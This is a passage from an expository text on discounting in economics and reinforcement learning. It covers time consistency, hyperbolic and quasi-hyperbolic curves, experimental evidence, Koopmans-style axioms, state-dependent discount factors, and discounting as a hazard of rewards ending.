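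Such an agent becomes more patient as it ages. The weights from day t onwards add up to 1/t, and those from day 2t onwards add up to half of that, so half of the remaining weight lies in the next t days. This is the next ten days on day 10 and the next thousand on day 1,000. On day 1, a reward ten days away counts for about 1.5% as much as an immediate one. This rises to 83% on day 100 and 98% on day 1,000.

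Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, shows that an agent that adds up utilities over time makes consistent plans exactly when the weighted utility of consumption splits into two factors, one that depends on the date of decision and one that depends on the date of consumption. The first factor multiplies everything the agent is comparing, so it can't affect the choice.

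In one of Drouhin's examples, a person of age t gives utility at age s the weight t/s. At 20 she gives utility at age 40 half the weight of utility now, and at 40 she does the same for utility at age 80. In another example, the weights rise and fall with the seasons, as they might for someone who enjoys things more in summer. Weighting utility by the chance of surviving to a given age is also consistent, and the resulting curve need not be exponential. Drouhin therefore rejects the common view that exponential discounting is the only consistent way to add up utilities over time.

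The drawback of tying weights to dates is that the agent's behavior depends on how long its clock has been running. In the workshop, an owner with weights of 1/(s(s+1)) would leave a worn machine alone until about day 47 and repair every worn machine after that, even though the machine works the same way throughout. Her policy must therefore depend on the date as well as the machine's state. Two owners with identical machines could disagree merely because one had opened her workshop earlier.

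Exponential discounting avoids this dependence on the date, which is a good reason to use it in a problem whose rules never change. The case for it is weaker when the date already matters for other reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In his example, someone's preferences about having wine on a particular day violate stationarity, but she never disagrees with her future self about them.

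### Why keep to a plan at all?

After deriving the constant rate of exponential discounting, Strotz wrote that he had so far "adduced no reason why an individual should have such a special discount function". Someone who gives extra weight to the immediate present will satisfy her current preferences better by binding her later selves to a plan, if she can, than by adopting an exponential curve.

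Later in the paper, Strotz suggested that most people are born with discount curves that favor immediate pleasures, and that parents and society teach them to replace those curves with exponential ones. In some people the training changes their tastes. Others only learn to behave consistently, and they lapse into what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances". On this account, exponential discounting is a learned discipline that helps people stick to their earlier plans.

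Consistency alone does not determine which exponential curve a person should adopt. Strotz doubted that this question had a simple answer, because he thought of a person over time as many individuals with competing interests. He compared them to brothers who share the income from an estate. The eldest divides it each year, knowing that the next brother will take over when he dies. Each brother cares about the others but gives their interests different weights. Consistency would keep the brothers from undoing one another's plans, but they would still have to choose whose weights to use.

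### Caring about later selves

Thinking of a person as a series of selves also gives another way to read the recursion for the return. Write u_t for the reward at step t and V_t for the return from that step on, now read as the agent's total welfare:

V_t = u_t + γV_{t+1}

The present self cares directly only about its own reward and the total welfare of the next self. The next self cares about the one after it, so the present self cares about the distant future indirectly, through the selves in between.

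Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, show how to recover this direct concern from any discount curve. Let A(t) be the weight that the present self gives to the total welfare of the self t steps ahead. A reward one step ahead matters only through the next self, so D(1) = A(1). A reward two steps ahead matters directly, through A(2), and also through the next self's concern for the self after it, which contributes A(1) × A(1). Therefore

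A(2) = D(2) − D(1)²

Under exponential discounting, the direct weight on the self two steps ahead is γ² − γ² = 0, and the direct weights at all longer delays are also zero. The hyperbolic curve 1/(1+t) has direct weights of 1/2, 1/12 and 1/24 on the next three selves. The curve 1/(1+t²) has a direct weight of −1/20 at two steps, so an agent with that curve would want its self two steps ahead to be worse off, other things being equal, even though it gives every reward a positive weight.

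Sáez-Martí and Weibull also analyze quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives rewards the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. Economists use a β below 1 to represent present bias, an extra preference for the present. Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about later ones, and Laibson applied it to individuals in 1997. Today, a person values a reward the day after tomorrow γ times as much as the same reward tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, that ratio drops to βγ, so she may reverse her choice.

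The direct weights of a person with a low β can be read as showing concern for her welfare beyond next year, rather than shortsightedness. Sáez-Martí and Weibull use β = 0.55 and γ = 0.96 per year, from an estimate by Laibson and colleagues based on US data. With these values, a person puts a direct weight of about 0.53 on her total welfare next year and 0.23 on her total welfare the year after. An exponential discounter puts no direct weight on her total welfare two years ahead.

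In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue against exponential discounting. In their example, you have won a trip to Hawaii and leave in two weeks. Next week, your well-being will already depend on the trip. If today you consider only what next week's self will consume that week, you overlook that she too looks ahead. If instead you care about the trip only because next week's self does, your view is coherent, but Galperti and Strulovici see no reason why you shouldn't also care directly about the self who goes to Hawaii. They call a person fully forward-looking if she cares directly about her well-being at every future date, and they prove that such a person is time inconsistent.

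Suppose someone gives a direct weight of 0.4 to tomorrow's total welfare and 0.16 to the total welfare of the day after. A reward tomorrow then has a weight of 0.4, and a reward the day after has a weight of 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. Offered 100 tomorrow or 150 the day after, she values them today at 40 and 48 and plans to wait. When tomorrow comes, she values them at 100 and 60 and takes the 100. She switches because the later reward's value today includes the welfare she would get tomorrow from looking forward to it, which no longer adds to the reward's value once tomorrow arrives.

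One reply is that this method counts the same trip more than once. If next week's self enjoys looking forward to Hawaii, her enjoyment is a reward that belongs in next week's u_t. If she merely judges that her future is going well, without enjoying the thought, it is not clear that anything good happens to her next week. The exponential formula counts the trip once, at a discount, and the chain still connects today's self to the self who travels. Galperti and Strulovici note, however, that models with separate pleasures of anticipation can produce inconsistency too. Their argument shows that a person may reverse a plan for reasons other than a weakness for immediate pleasure.

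### How people choose

Much of the evidence on human discounting comes from choices between sums of money at different dates. In a 2002 review, Frederick and colleagues found several regular patterns that contradict the standard exponential model. They also found "spectacular variation" in discount rates across three decades of studies, which makes it hard to believe that the experiments all measured one stable preference.

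A common experiment asks each person to choose between a small immediate reward and a larger later one, and then between the same rewards with both moved further into the future. Someone who takes the immediate reward but would wait in the distant case violates stationarity. Because she answers both questions on the same day, her answers don't show whether she would change her plan as time passes. To test that, an experimenter must ask her again when the date of the smaller reward arrives.

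Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 that day and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. The students then made the same choices with the $100 due in four weeks and the other payment in five. Four weeks later they chose again between $100 at once and a payment in a week. The main experiment had 117 usable subjects. In a second version, with 59, Halevy used a five-week gap and did not tell students in advance what they would do in the second part.

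Because any two of the three properties imply the third, a student's choices can show all three properties, exactly one or none.

| Properties shown in the $100 choices | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

About 48% of students in the main experiment were time consistent, and 42% in the second version. Ignoring differences of $1 raises these figures to about 60% and 56%. Hyperbolic discounting predicts choices that are time invariant but not stationary, with less patience when the smaller reward is immediate. Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second version chose that way. A test on a single day would have missed the inconsistency of students whose choices were stationary but changed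 between the two dates.

Some of these students may not have been expressing a preference about time. On average, they wanted about $103.70 in a week to give up $100 that day, a rate that would turn $100 into more than $650 in a year. Halevy suggests that some were short of cash on one of the two dates. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who chose every immediate payment in at least one of the two $100 lists that offered one, only 4 were time invariant. Others may have doubted that the later payment would arrive, or that they would be there to collect it. An agent that believes future rewards are risky can have a non-exponential curve and still keep to its plans.

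Money is also an imperfect stand-in for reward. A student who receives $100 today can spend it next month, so her choice of payment date may not show when she wants to enjoy herself. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) therefore studied how people divided tedious work between dates, and ran a companion study with money. They found very little time inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more present bias in choices about work. People who showed more present bias over work were also more likely to want a commitment device binding them to their earlier decisions.

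Halevy questioned this contrast, based on an earlier version of the work. Subjects made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. In the main effort experiment, the early and late decisions also had different chances of being carried out. A replication removed the difference in chances, but according to Halevy, the change in effort choices was then significant only at high interest rates.

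However, chance may have the opposite effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. Reddinger found far greater present bias when the workers were certain that their decision would take effect. Experimenters often pick one of a subject's choices at random and carry out only that one, so they may have underestimated present bias.

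Other studies suggest that this pull varies a lot between people and settings. Halevy lists estimates ranging from 17% to 54% for the share of people who become less patient as rewards get closer. In the same list, 11% of smokers offered a savings account that would commit them to quitting accepted it, and 35% of workers took up pay schemes that committed them to working harder. These results are evidence against exponential discounting as a description of everyone, but they don't establish that a single hyperbolic curve should replace it.

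### When an exponential model is good enough

Even if a person discounts hyperbolically, an exponential model may be good enough for some purposes. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies software that decides when to encourage someone to pursue a distant goal. In one example, an app reminds a patient that physical therapy will let her return to a favorite sport. The patient discounts by 1/(1+kt), and a distraction such as television offers a smaller reward sooner. The app has to predict whether she will choose the goal without a reminder.

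Moore and colleagues recommend modeling the app's user, who discounts hyperbolically, with the exponential discount factor γ = 1/(1+k), the weight she gives a reward one step away. Each further step multiplies her hyperbolic weight by (1+kt)/(1+k(t+1)), which is never less than 1/(1+k). The exponential model therefore never overstates how much she values a distant goal compared with a nearer distraction, so whenever she would choose the distraction, the model predicts that she will. If the app also assumes that its reminders are as effective as possible, it never misses a reminder she needs, although it may send some she doesn't. An established alternative, γ = e^(−k), has the same guarantee but sends more unnecessary reminders because it underestimates her patience more. With k = 1, the two factors are 0.5 and about 0.37.

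The proof assumes that each action's result is certain, the patient receives no rewards along the way, and her choices contain no randomness. Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated problems, in most of which the software had to learn the effects of actions. In these tests the exponential model with γ = 1/(1+k) did better than the hyperbolic models, even though the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters. A hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately overall, but its remaining errors led to more missed reminders. When the software was given the true effects of actions, the hyperbolic model performed as well as the best possible policy. So the exponential model did better because it coped better with the software's incomplete information about those effects.

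These results apply to small problems with simulated people. Moore and colleagues call the evidence for hyperbolic discounting overwhelming, which is hard to reconcile with Halevy's findings. Their model also leaves out preference reversals, because each simulated person follows a fixed policy and does not reconsider it as the rewards get closer. In the choice between 50 and 100, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100 when both are ten days or more away, so by the model's standard she would need no reminder, even though she will take the 50 when it arrives unless something stops her.

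## Do axioms of rational preference lead to a constant discount factor?

The argument from consistency assumes that an agent adds up weighted rewards. Another approach starts with only a ranking of whole futures and works out when that ranking is equivalent to comparing discounted sums. Koopmans (1960) was the first to take this approach, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He proved that a few simple conditions on a ranking of endless consumption streams imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs".

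In *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) set out to repair gaps in Koopmans's analysis. Koopmans never stated which streams the person has to rank. If she must rank all of them, his conditions also imply a limit on how good any one day can be, because otherwise some streams would improve so fast that their discounted sum would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues let the ranking leave out such streams, as long as it covers every stream that eventually becomes constant.

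### Seven conditions on a ranking

Suppose a person ranks endless menus with one dinner a day. Bleichrodt and colleagues require the following:

- Her ranking is complete and transitive. She can compare any two menus, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- The first day matters. For at least one pair of menus that differ only in today's dinner, she prefers one to the other.
- The ranking is continuous. A tiny change in the portions on one day, or in a portion that repeats forever, cannot turn a clearly better menu into a clearly worse one.
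- Every menu has a constant equivalent, a single dinner that she would find just as good if she ate it every day.
- The remote future does not decide. If she prefers a menu to soup every day, she still prefers it when soup replaces every dinner after some sufficiently distant day. The same holds if she prefers the soup.
- Trade-offs between the first two days do not depend on the rest. If she prefers fish today and soup tomorrow to the reverse order when pasta follows, she prefers it whatever follows.
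- The ranking is stationary, which for menus means that dropping a shared first dinner and moving everything else forward a day does not change her preference.

A ranking meets all seven conditions exactly when there is a continuous reward function u and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that she ranks menus by

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

Her ranking determines γ uniquely, and it determines u except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem therefore gives both the rewards and the discount factor without assuming any rewards.

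### From a ranking to a discounted sum

The proof first shows that she ranks menus by a sum with one term for each day. Her trade-offs between days 1 and 2 do not depend on the other days, and by stationarity the same is true of days 2 and 3, days 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, and a theorem that William Gorman published in 1968 implies that when overlapping groups of days are independent in this way, every group of days is. She therefore ranks menus by V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + ….

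Stationarity also connects the terms, because putting the same dinner in front of every menu leaves her ranking unchanged. V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … must therefore rank menus in the same order as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …. Two such sums that give the same order can differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. The same factor γ scales every term, so apart from added constants, V₂ is γ times V₁, V₃ is γ times V₂, and so on.

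It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R(α) be the value of eating dinner α every day. Putting one more α in front gives the same menu, so

R(α) = u(α) + γR(α)

If γ were 1, u(α) would have to be zero for every dinner, so the first day would not matter. If γ were greater than 1, R(α) would be u(α)/(1−γ), which has the opposite sign to u(α). For example, with γ = 2 and a reward of 2 for cake and 1 for bread, cake forever is worth −2 and bread forever is worth −1. But cake for one day followed by bread forever is worth 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, and cake for ten days followed by bread forever is worth 1,022. She would prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread forever to cake forever, which the condition on the remote future rules out.

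### Where the impatience comes from

None of the seven conditions mentions a preference for earlier rewards. Rawat lists impatience among Koopmans's axioms, but it is a conclusion of the theorem.

The conclusion depends on menus that never end, because the equation for R(α) holds only if adding a day leaves the menu unchanged. Someone planning for a fixed 30 days can use γ = 1 or γ = 1.1 and still have a complete, continuous ranking with independent trade-offs.

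An agent with γ = 1 can also rank some endless streams, by preferring the one whose running total eventually stays ahead. But this ranking is not continuous. Compare a reward of 0 every day with a reward of 1 today followed by α every day. If α is 0, the second stream is better. If α is −0.001, the second stream's total falls below 0 after a thousand days and keeps falling, so it is worse. The preference reverses for any negative α, however close to 0.

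An agent with γ below 1 has no such jump, because the second stream's value declines smoothly as α falls. But the jump may not be a mistake, since a small loss on every future day adds up to an unlimited loss. Someone who gives all days equal weight could accept the jump and reject continuity. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved an impossibility result about this conflict between continuity and equal treatment.

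Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, offers a more intuitive argument. If we delay two streams that differ today by putting the same day in front of both, they then have a day in common and should seem less different, which means that a difference tomorrow counts for less than one today. But an agent with γ = 1 can agree that the delayed streams share a day and still find the difference between them just as large, so the claim that the difference shrinks already assumes discounting.

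### When one day affects another

The independence condition fails for many ordinary preferences. Someone who likes variety may prefer fish today and soup tomorrow if she will have fish the day after, but prefer the reverse order if she will have soup. Habits can also violate the condition. If drinking expensive wine today will make cheap wine taste worse to someone, it may be worth buying only if she can afford it afterwards too. Someone who likes her income to rise may prefer a salary of 40 and then 50 to the reverse if 60 follows, but prefer 50 and then 40 if 30 follows, to avoid a drop of 20.

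*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) drops independence altogether. In this model the weights on the rewards in a sequence add up to one, so adding a reward changes the weights on the others. One axiom requires the value of a sequence to lie between the value of its last reward and the value of the sequence without that reward. Two excellent days are therefore better than the same two days followed by a merely good one. A discounted sum of positive rewards cannot produce this ranking.

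The usual reply is to include the relevant past in the state. If the state records yesterday's dinner, fish can bring a reward of 8 after soup and 5 after fish, and the agent can add up the rewards. Pitis generalizes this by grouping all histories that end in the same external state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, and treating each group as one internal state. There may be uncountably many groups, even if there are only a few external states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also works with full histories, and gives the agent a separate preference over plans for each history.

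Recording yesterday's dinner in the state preserves the sum, but Koopmans's theorem no longer applies. His proof requires that a person can compare sequences of dinners in any order. A state that records fish for yesterday's dinner cannot follow a day of soup, so many of the comparisons the proof uses no longer make sense.

### Risky futures

Koopmans's theorem also covers only streams whose outcomes are certain. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended the approach to lotteries over streams. He assumed that a person values a lottery at its expected utility, the average utility of the possible streams weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed stationarity, and that what she consumes today does not affect her preferences among risky futures. He did not assume the converse, so her preferences about today may depend on what comes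 later. Utility then has the form

U(c, later) = v(c) + B(c) × U(later)

where c is today's consumption. The discount factor B(c) depends on c, and need not be constant.

For example, a feast might have v = 4 and B = 0.5, and a quiet day v = 1 and B = 0.9. If the rest of the stream is worth 5, the feast gives 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and the quiet day gives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the feast is better. If the rest is worth 10, the feast gives 9 and the quiet day gives 10, so the quiet day is better. This person's choice today depends on how much the rest of the stream is worth, which Koopmans's independence condition does not allow.

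Epstein proved that B(c) is always below 1. His assumptions put upper and lower limits on utility. If B(c) were 1.1 for some c, adding a hundred days of c to the start of two streams would multiply the difference between their utilities by about 13,800, and enough further days would take it past any limit. Impatience therefore holds for all streams in his setting, whereas Koopmans had established it only for some. Epstein attributed the stronger result to uncertainty. The lotteries make the sizes of utility differences meaningful, which lets the limits on utility rule out a factor above 1, but they do not give anyone a reason to want rewards sooner.

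Epstein got a constant factor by also assuming that preferences among lotteries over the first two periods do not depend on later consumption. Assuming this for the first period alone is not enough, because B(c) could still vary as a + b × v(c), where a and b are constants.

### A discount factor for each action

Pitis applied this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions and does not simply receive a stream. His agent ranks prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and the policy may take account of the history. He does not start from single trajectories, because when an agent takes a risk and is lucky, it is unclear whether to judge the risk or the result. He assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or on what happened earlier. His seven axioms are:

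1. The agent never prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. If it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
3. If it prefers p to q, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.
4. If it prefers p to q and q to r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
5. Two policies that produce the same behavior from a state are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
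6. The agent ranks its later plans in the same way just before taking an action and just after, when it does not yet know where the action has led.
7. Following one policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The first four axioms concern lotteries over prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function U. U is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit.

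Now suppose the agent is in state s and about to take action a. It can score each later plan by the utility of taking a and then following the plan. It can also score the plan by its expected utility from the next state, s′. By axiom 6, both scores rank all the plans in the same order, including random mixtures of plans. They can therefore differ only in their zero and unit, which means that

U(s, a, then plan) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′, plan)]

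where R(s,a) is a reward, Γ(s,a) is a positive number and E is the average over possible next states. Nothing in this argument ties the value of Γ for one action to its value for another. The axioms therefore lead to discounting, but with a factor that can vary between states and actions.

### The cliff example

Pitis illustrates this with a walk along a cliff with high, middle and low paths. At each step the walker either stays on her path or jumps down one level, and can never climb back up. He assigns utilities to seven walks. The last column gives their values in a model with one state for each path and a fixed γ of 0.9.

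| Walk | Stated utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| High, jump to middle and then low at once | 70 | 70 |
| Middle for one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then jump to middle and low | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

To match the first five utilities, a step along the middle path must bring a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards are worth −20 and −30, so the model ranks the last two walks in the wrong order. Changing γ does not help, because the two rewards are 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, and dividing each by 1 − γ makes the middle path worth exactly 10 more than the high path for every γ below 1.

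The stated utilities nevertheless satisfy all seven axioms. They fit a model in which a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5, a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875, and every other step has a Γ of 0.9.

The example is only as convincing as these utilities, which Pitis stipulates. It would be odd for each step on the high path to halve the importance of everything later without some reason. One possible reason is that the high path is more dangerous, so someone who walks there is less likely to reach whatever comes next.

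Γ can even exceed 1 for some actions. Suppose the high path is slippery, and half the time a walker who tries to stay on it slides down to the middle path, from which she then jumps to the low one. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 1.2, the utility of trying to stay there satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. Her total would be infinite if she never slipped, but the probability of that is zero. Epstein's argument against factors above 1 does not apply, because no policy lets her put a hundred steps of the high path in front of another walk. Pitis sees no reason to require preferences about impossible sequences, and compares them to a chess game in which the same pawn move is repeated forever. Axiom 7 still requires discounting in the long run.

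### Any γ can reproduce the best policy

A fixed γ is enough if the agent always acts optimally. Let U\*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let U\*(s′) be the utility of acting as well as possible from the next state. Pick any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define a new reward as

R′(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

If the agent takes its best action, adding back the discounted utility of the next state gives U\*. The best policy's value in the new model therefore equals its true utility, and that policy remains the best. Pitis proves that for each γ this is the only reward function that preserves the utility of every action followed by optimal behavior. Even γ = 0 works, because each action's reward already includes all its future consequences. So someone who watches an optimal agent without knowing its rewards cannot tell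 what γ it uses.

Building such a reward function requires knowing the best policy's utility in advance, and the function may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. The rewards behind the γ = 0.9 column of the table are an example. Suppose a walker on the high path has not discovered that she can jump from the middle path to the low one. Staying high is actually worth 50, and moving to the middle path and staying there is worth −2. In the fixed-γ model, these values are −30 and −20, so she would leave the better path.

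Pitis also derives how far the model is from the truth. For a policy that stays in one state forever,

U\* − U = (V\* − V) × (1−γ)/(1−Γ)

where V is the policy's value in the model and V\* is the best possible value. In the model, staying on either the high or the middle path falls 100 short of the best policy from there. The true shortfalls are 100 × 0.1/0.5 = 20 on the high path and 100 × 0.1/0.125 = 80 on the middle path. A single γ hides the difference.

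Variable discount factors were already in use for practical reasons. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (White, 2016) lets the factor depend on each transition between states. A transition that ends an episode has a factor of 0, so later rewards don't count, and the same formula covers both episodic and continuing tasks. White kept the factor between 0 and 1, while Pitis's axioms support a slightly more general version of her proposal that also allows factors above 1.

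### What makes a reward sum possible

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask which goals an agent can pursue by maximizing a sum of rewards. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, an undiscounted sum of rewards can always represent them. The reward for each step is the change in the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

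Bowling and colleagues therefore look for a reward that depends only on the latest transition t, which consists of one observation and one action. They add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write tA for the history in which t happens first and then A. For any A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- tA with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

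If γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a coin flip, and the agent does not care which history t delays. If γ(t) is below 1, the same coin flip would make it prefer to delay the worse history. Setting the expected utilities of the two lotteries equal gives

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting a transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). For example, if A has utility 10, B has utility 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, then the utility of tA is 3 higher than that of tB. If B is instead the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, then u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). This is the recursion for the return, with a discount factor that can vary by transition.

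This formula covers several objectives. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, it gives the usual discounted sum. If γ(t) is always 1, it gives total reward. It also covers average reward, because in tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues prefer the policy whose running total is at least as high at every step from some point on, and a policy with a higher average reward must eventually get ahead. In the workshop, an owner who starts with a worn machine and repairs it has a lower expected total for 24 days than an owner who never repairs, but she moves ahead on day 25.

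γ = 1 is allowed here but not in Koopmans's theorem because the utilities apply only to finite histories, and the rule for comparing endless policies is neither continuous nor complete. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that a preference between two policies may go back and forth for a long time as long as it eventually settles. It never settles if one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The lead in total reward then changes at every step, so neither policy counts as better.

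The expected-utility axioms also exclude some goals. A driver who cares about speed only when two routes are equally safe violates the continuity axiom, because no gain in speed makes up for even the slightest increase in crash risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such lexicographic preferences, which a single reward cannot represent.

Bowling and colleagues write the upper limit of 1 on discount factors into their axiom as an extra restriction, so they do not derive impatience. They prove that, given expected utility, temporal γ-indifference with factors that may exceed 1 is equivalent to a condition resembling Koopmans's stationarity, under which an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers tA to tB.

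A constant γ likewise needs its own assumption. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers objectives with a fixed discount factor, so it replaces temporal γ-indifference with a narrower axiom that requires the same γ to work in every case. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) does not require this. It gives axioms for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. These axioms again lead to a discount factor that depends on the state and the action.

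## Can the discount factor stand for the risk that rewards will stop?

Neither consistency nor the axioms explain why an agent would want a reward sooner. Risk gives a plain reason, since a later reward may never arrive. Suppose that after each step the stream of rewards ends for good with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent gets the reward at step t only if the stream has survived t chances to end, and the probability of that is γᵗ. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting therefore expects a total of

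E[total] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

This is the discounted sum. If the rewards are random, their expected values replace r₀, r₁ and so on, because the ending does not depend on anything that happens before it. The two sums are equal for every policy, so the same policy is best under both.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the workshop's landlord closes the business for good. The chance that it is still open is 60.5% after 50 days and 36.6% after 100 days. These are the weights that γ = 0.99 gives to rewards at those delays. The workshop stays open for 100 days on average, which equals the effective horizon for γ = 0.99. An owner with a good machine who adds up her expected profits without discounting gets 639.7 if she repairs worn machines and 545.9 if she never does. If the nightly risk is 10%, her totals are those for γ = 0.9, and she should not repair. Repairing is better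 when the nightly risk is below 3/73, or about 4.1%, and never repairing is better when it is above that.

This owner does not prefer earlier rewards for their own sake. She is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and a reward of 1 in fifty days that she will receive even if the workshop has closed. An owner who uses γ = 0.99 because she cares less about later days would value the later reward at 0.605. The two owners would run their machines the same way, so their choices in the workshop would not reveal why each one discounts.

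The identity holds only for averages. With γ = 0.99, an endless reward of 1 per day has a discounted sum of exactly 100. With a 1% risk of closing each day, the undiscounted total is also 100 on average, but its standard deviation is about 99.5, and one workshop in a hundred closes after a single day. Someone who would give up some expected profit for a safer total would not value the two cases equally. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, therefore states the result for a risk-neutral recipient, one who cares only about the average.

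### When a constant γ gets the risk wrong

Dewanto and Gallagher give examples of endings outside the agent's control, such as someone shutting down a robot or bad weather wrecking an engine. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the ending depends on the agent's states or actions.

Suppose the workshop could burn down, with a daily risk of 10% when a worn machine is running and 1% otherwise. An owner who has only ever run worn machines sees a risk of 10%, sets γ = 0.9, and calculates that a worn machine is worth 50 if she leaves it alone and 30.3 if she repairs it. But using a constant γ assumes that the risk is the same whatever she does, when repairing the machine would lower it to 1%. With the lower risk included, the repair policy is worth 603.3 from a worn machine, about twelve times as much as leaving it alone.

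The remedy is to put the risk in the transitions by adding a state, "closed", that brings no rewards and that the owner can never leave. Each action has its own probability of leading there. Equivalently, the discount factor can vary with the state and action, as White and Pitis proposed for other reasons.

If the model already includes the chance of ending, discounting for the same risk counts it twice. Suppose the nightly risk of closing is 2.5%. The owner should repair, because the 0.975 chance of staying open is above the threshold of about 0.959. But if she includes the "closed" state and also discounts by 0.975, each day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.975² ≈ 0.951, and she wrongly decides never to repair. A second factor is justified only if it represents something else, such as interest.

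Discounting for risk can also count the same doubt twice. *A Bayesian Derivation of Discounting* (2025), a blog post, proposes using the agent's belief that a reward is still within reach as the discount factor. In its example, an agent at the mouth of a cave thinks there is a 60% chance that the path leads to a treasure worth 100 and a 40% chance that it leads to a pit, so walking forward is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. This works if the agent applies the 0.6 once. If the walk takes two steps and the agent learns nothing on the way, applying it at each step gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. The chance of finding the treasure is still 60%, because the agent is only unsure which cave it is in, and a second step doesn't add a new risk.

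### A risk of unknown size

In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the stream of rewards ends, given that it has not ended yet. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), give the example of a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen, while crows may eat them all first. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the berries survive to time t with probability e^(−λt). Weighting the reward by this probability is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A 1% risk per step corresponds to a λ of about 0.01005.

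The bird may not know how common crows are. Sozou supposed that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and asked how the recipient of a reward should discount it. Suppose that she thinks low rates more likely than high ones, with the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose mean is k. The chance that the reward survives to time t is then an average of exponential curves:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

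The average is exactly the hyperbolic curve. With k = 0.1 per step, a reward 10 steps away has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.37 if the hazard rate were known to be 0.1. At 100 steps, the weights are 0.091 and 0.000045. If the hazard rate is high, the stream has almost certainly ended before step 100, so nearly all of the weight at that delay comes from the chance that the rate is low. Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other curves, such as D(t) = (1−e^(−kt))/(kt) when every rate from 0 to k is equally likely.

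*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a stranger who offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would doubt the promise and take the million. But if the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day. With k = 0.2 per day, the $1.1 million is worth about $917,000 in the first choice. In the second, the extra day reduces the reward's value by only about 0.3%.

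### Surviving is evidence

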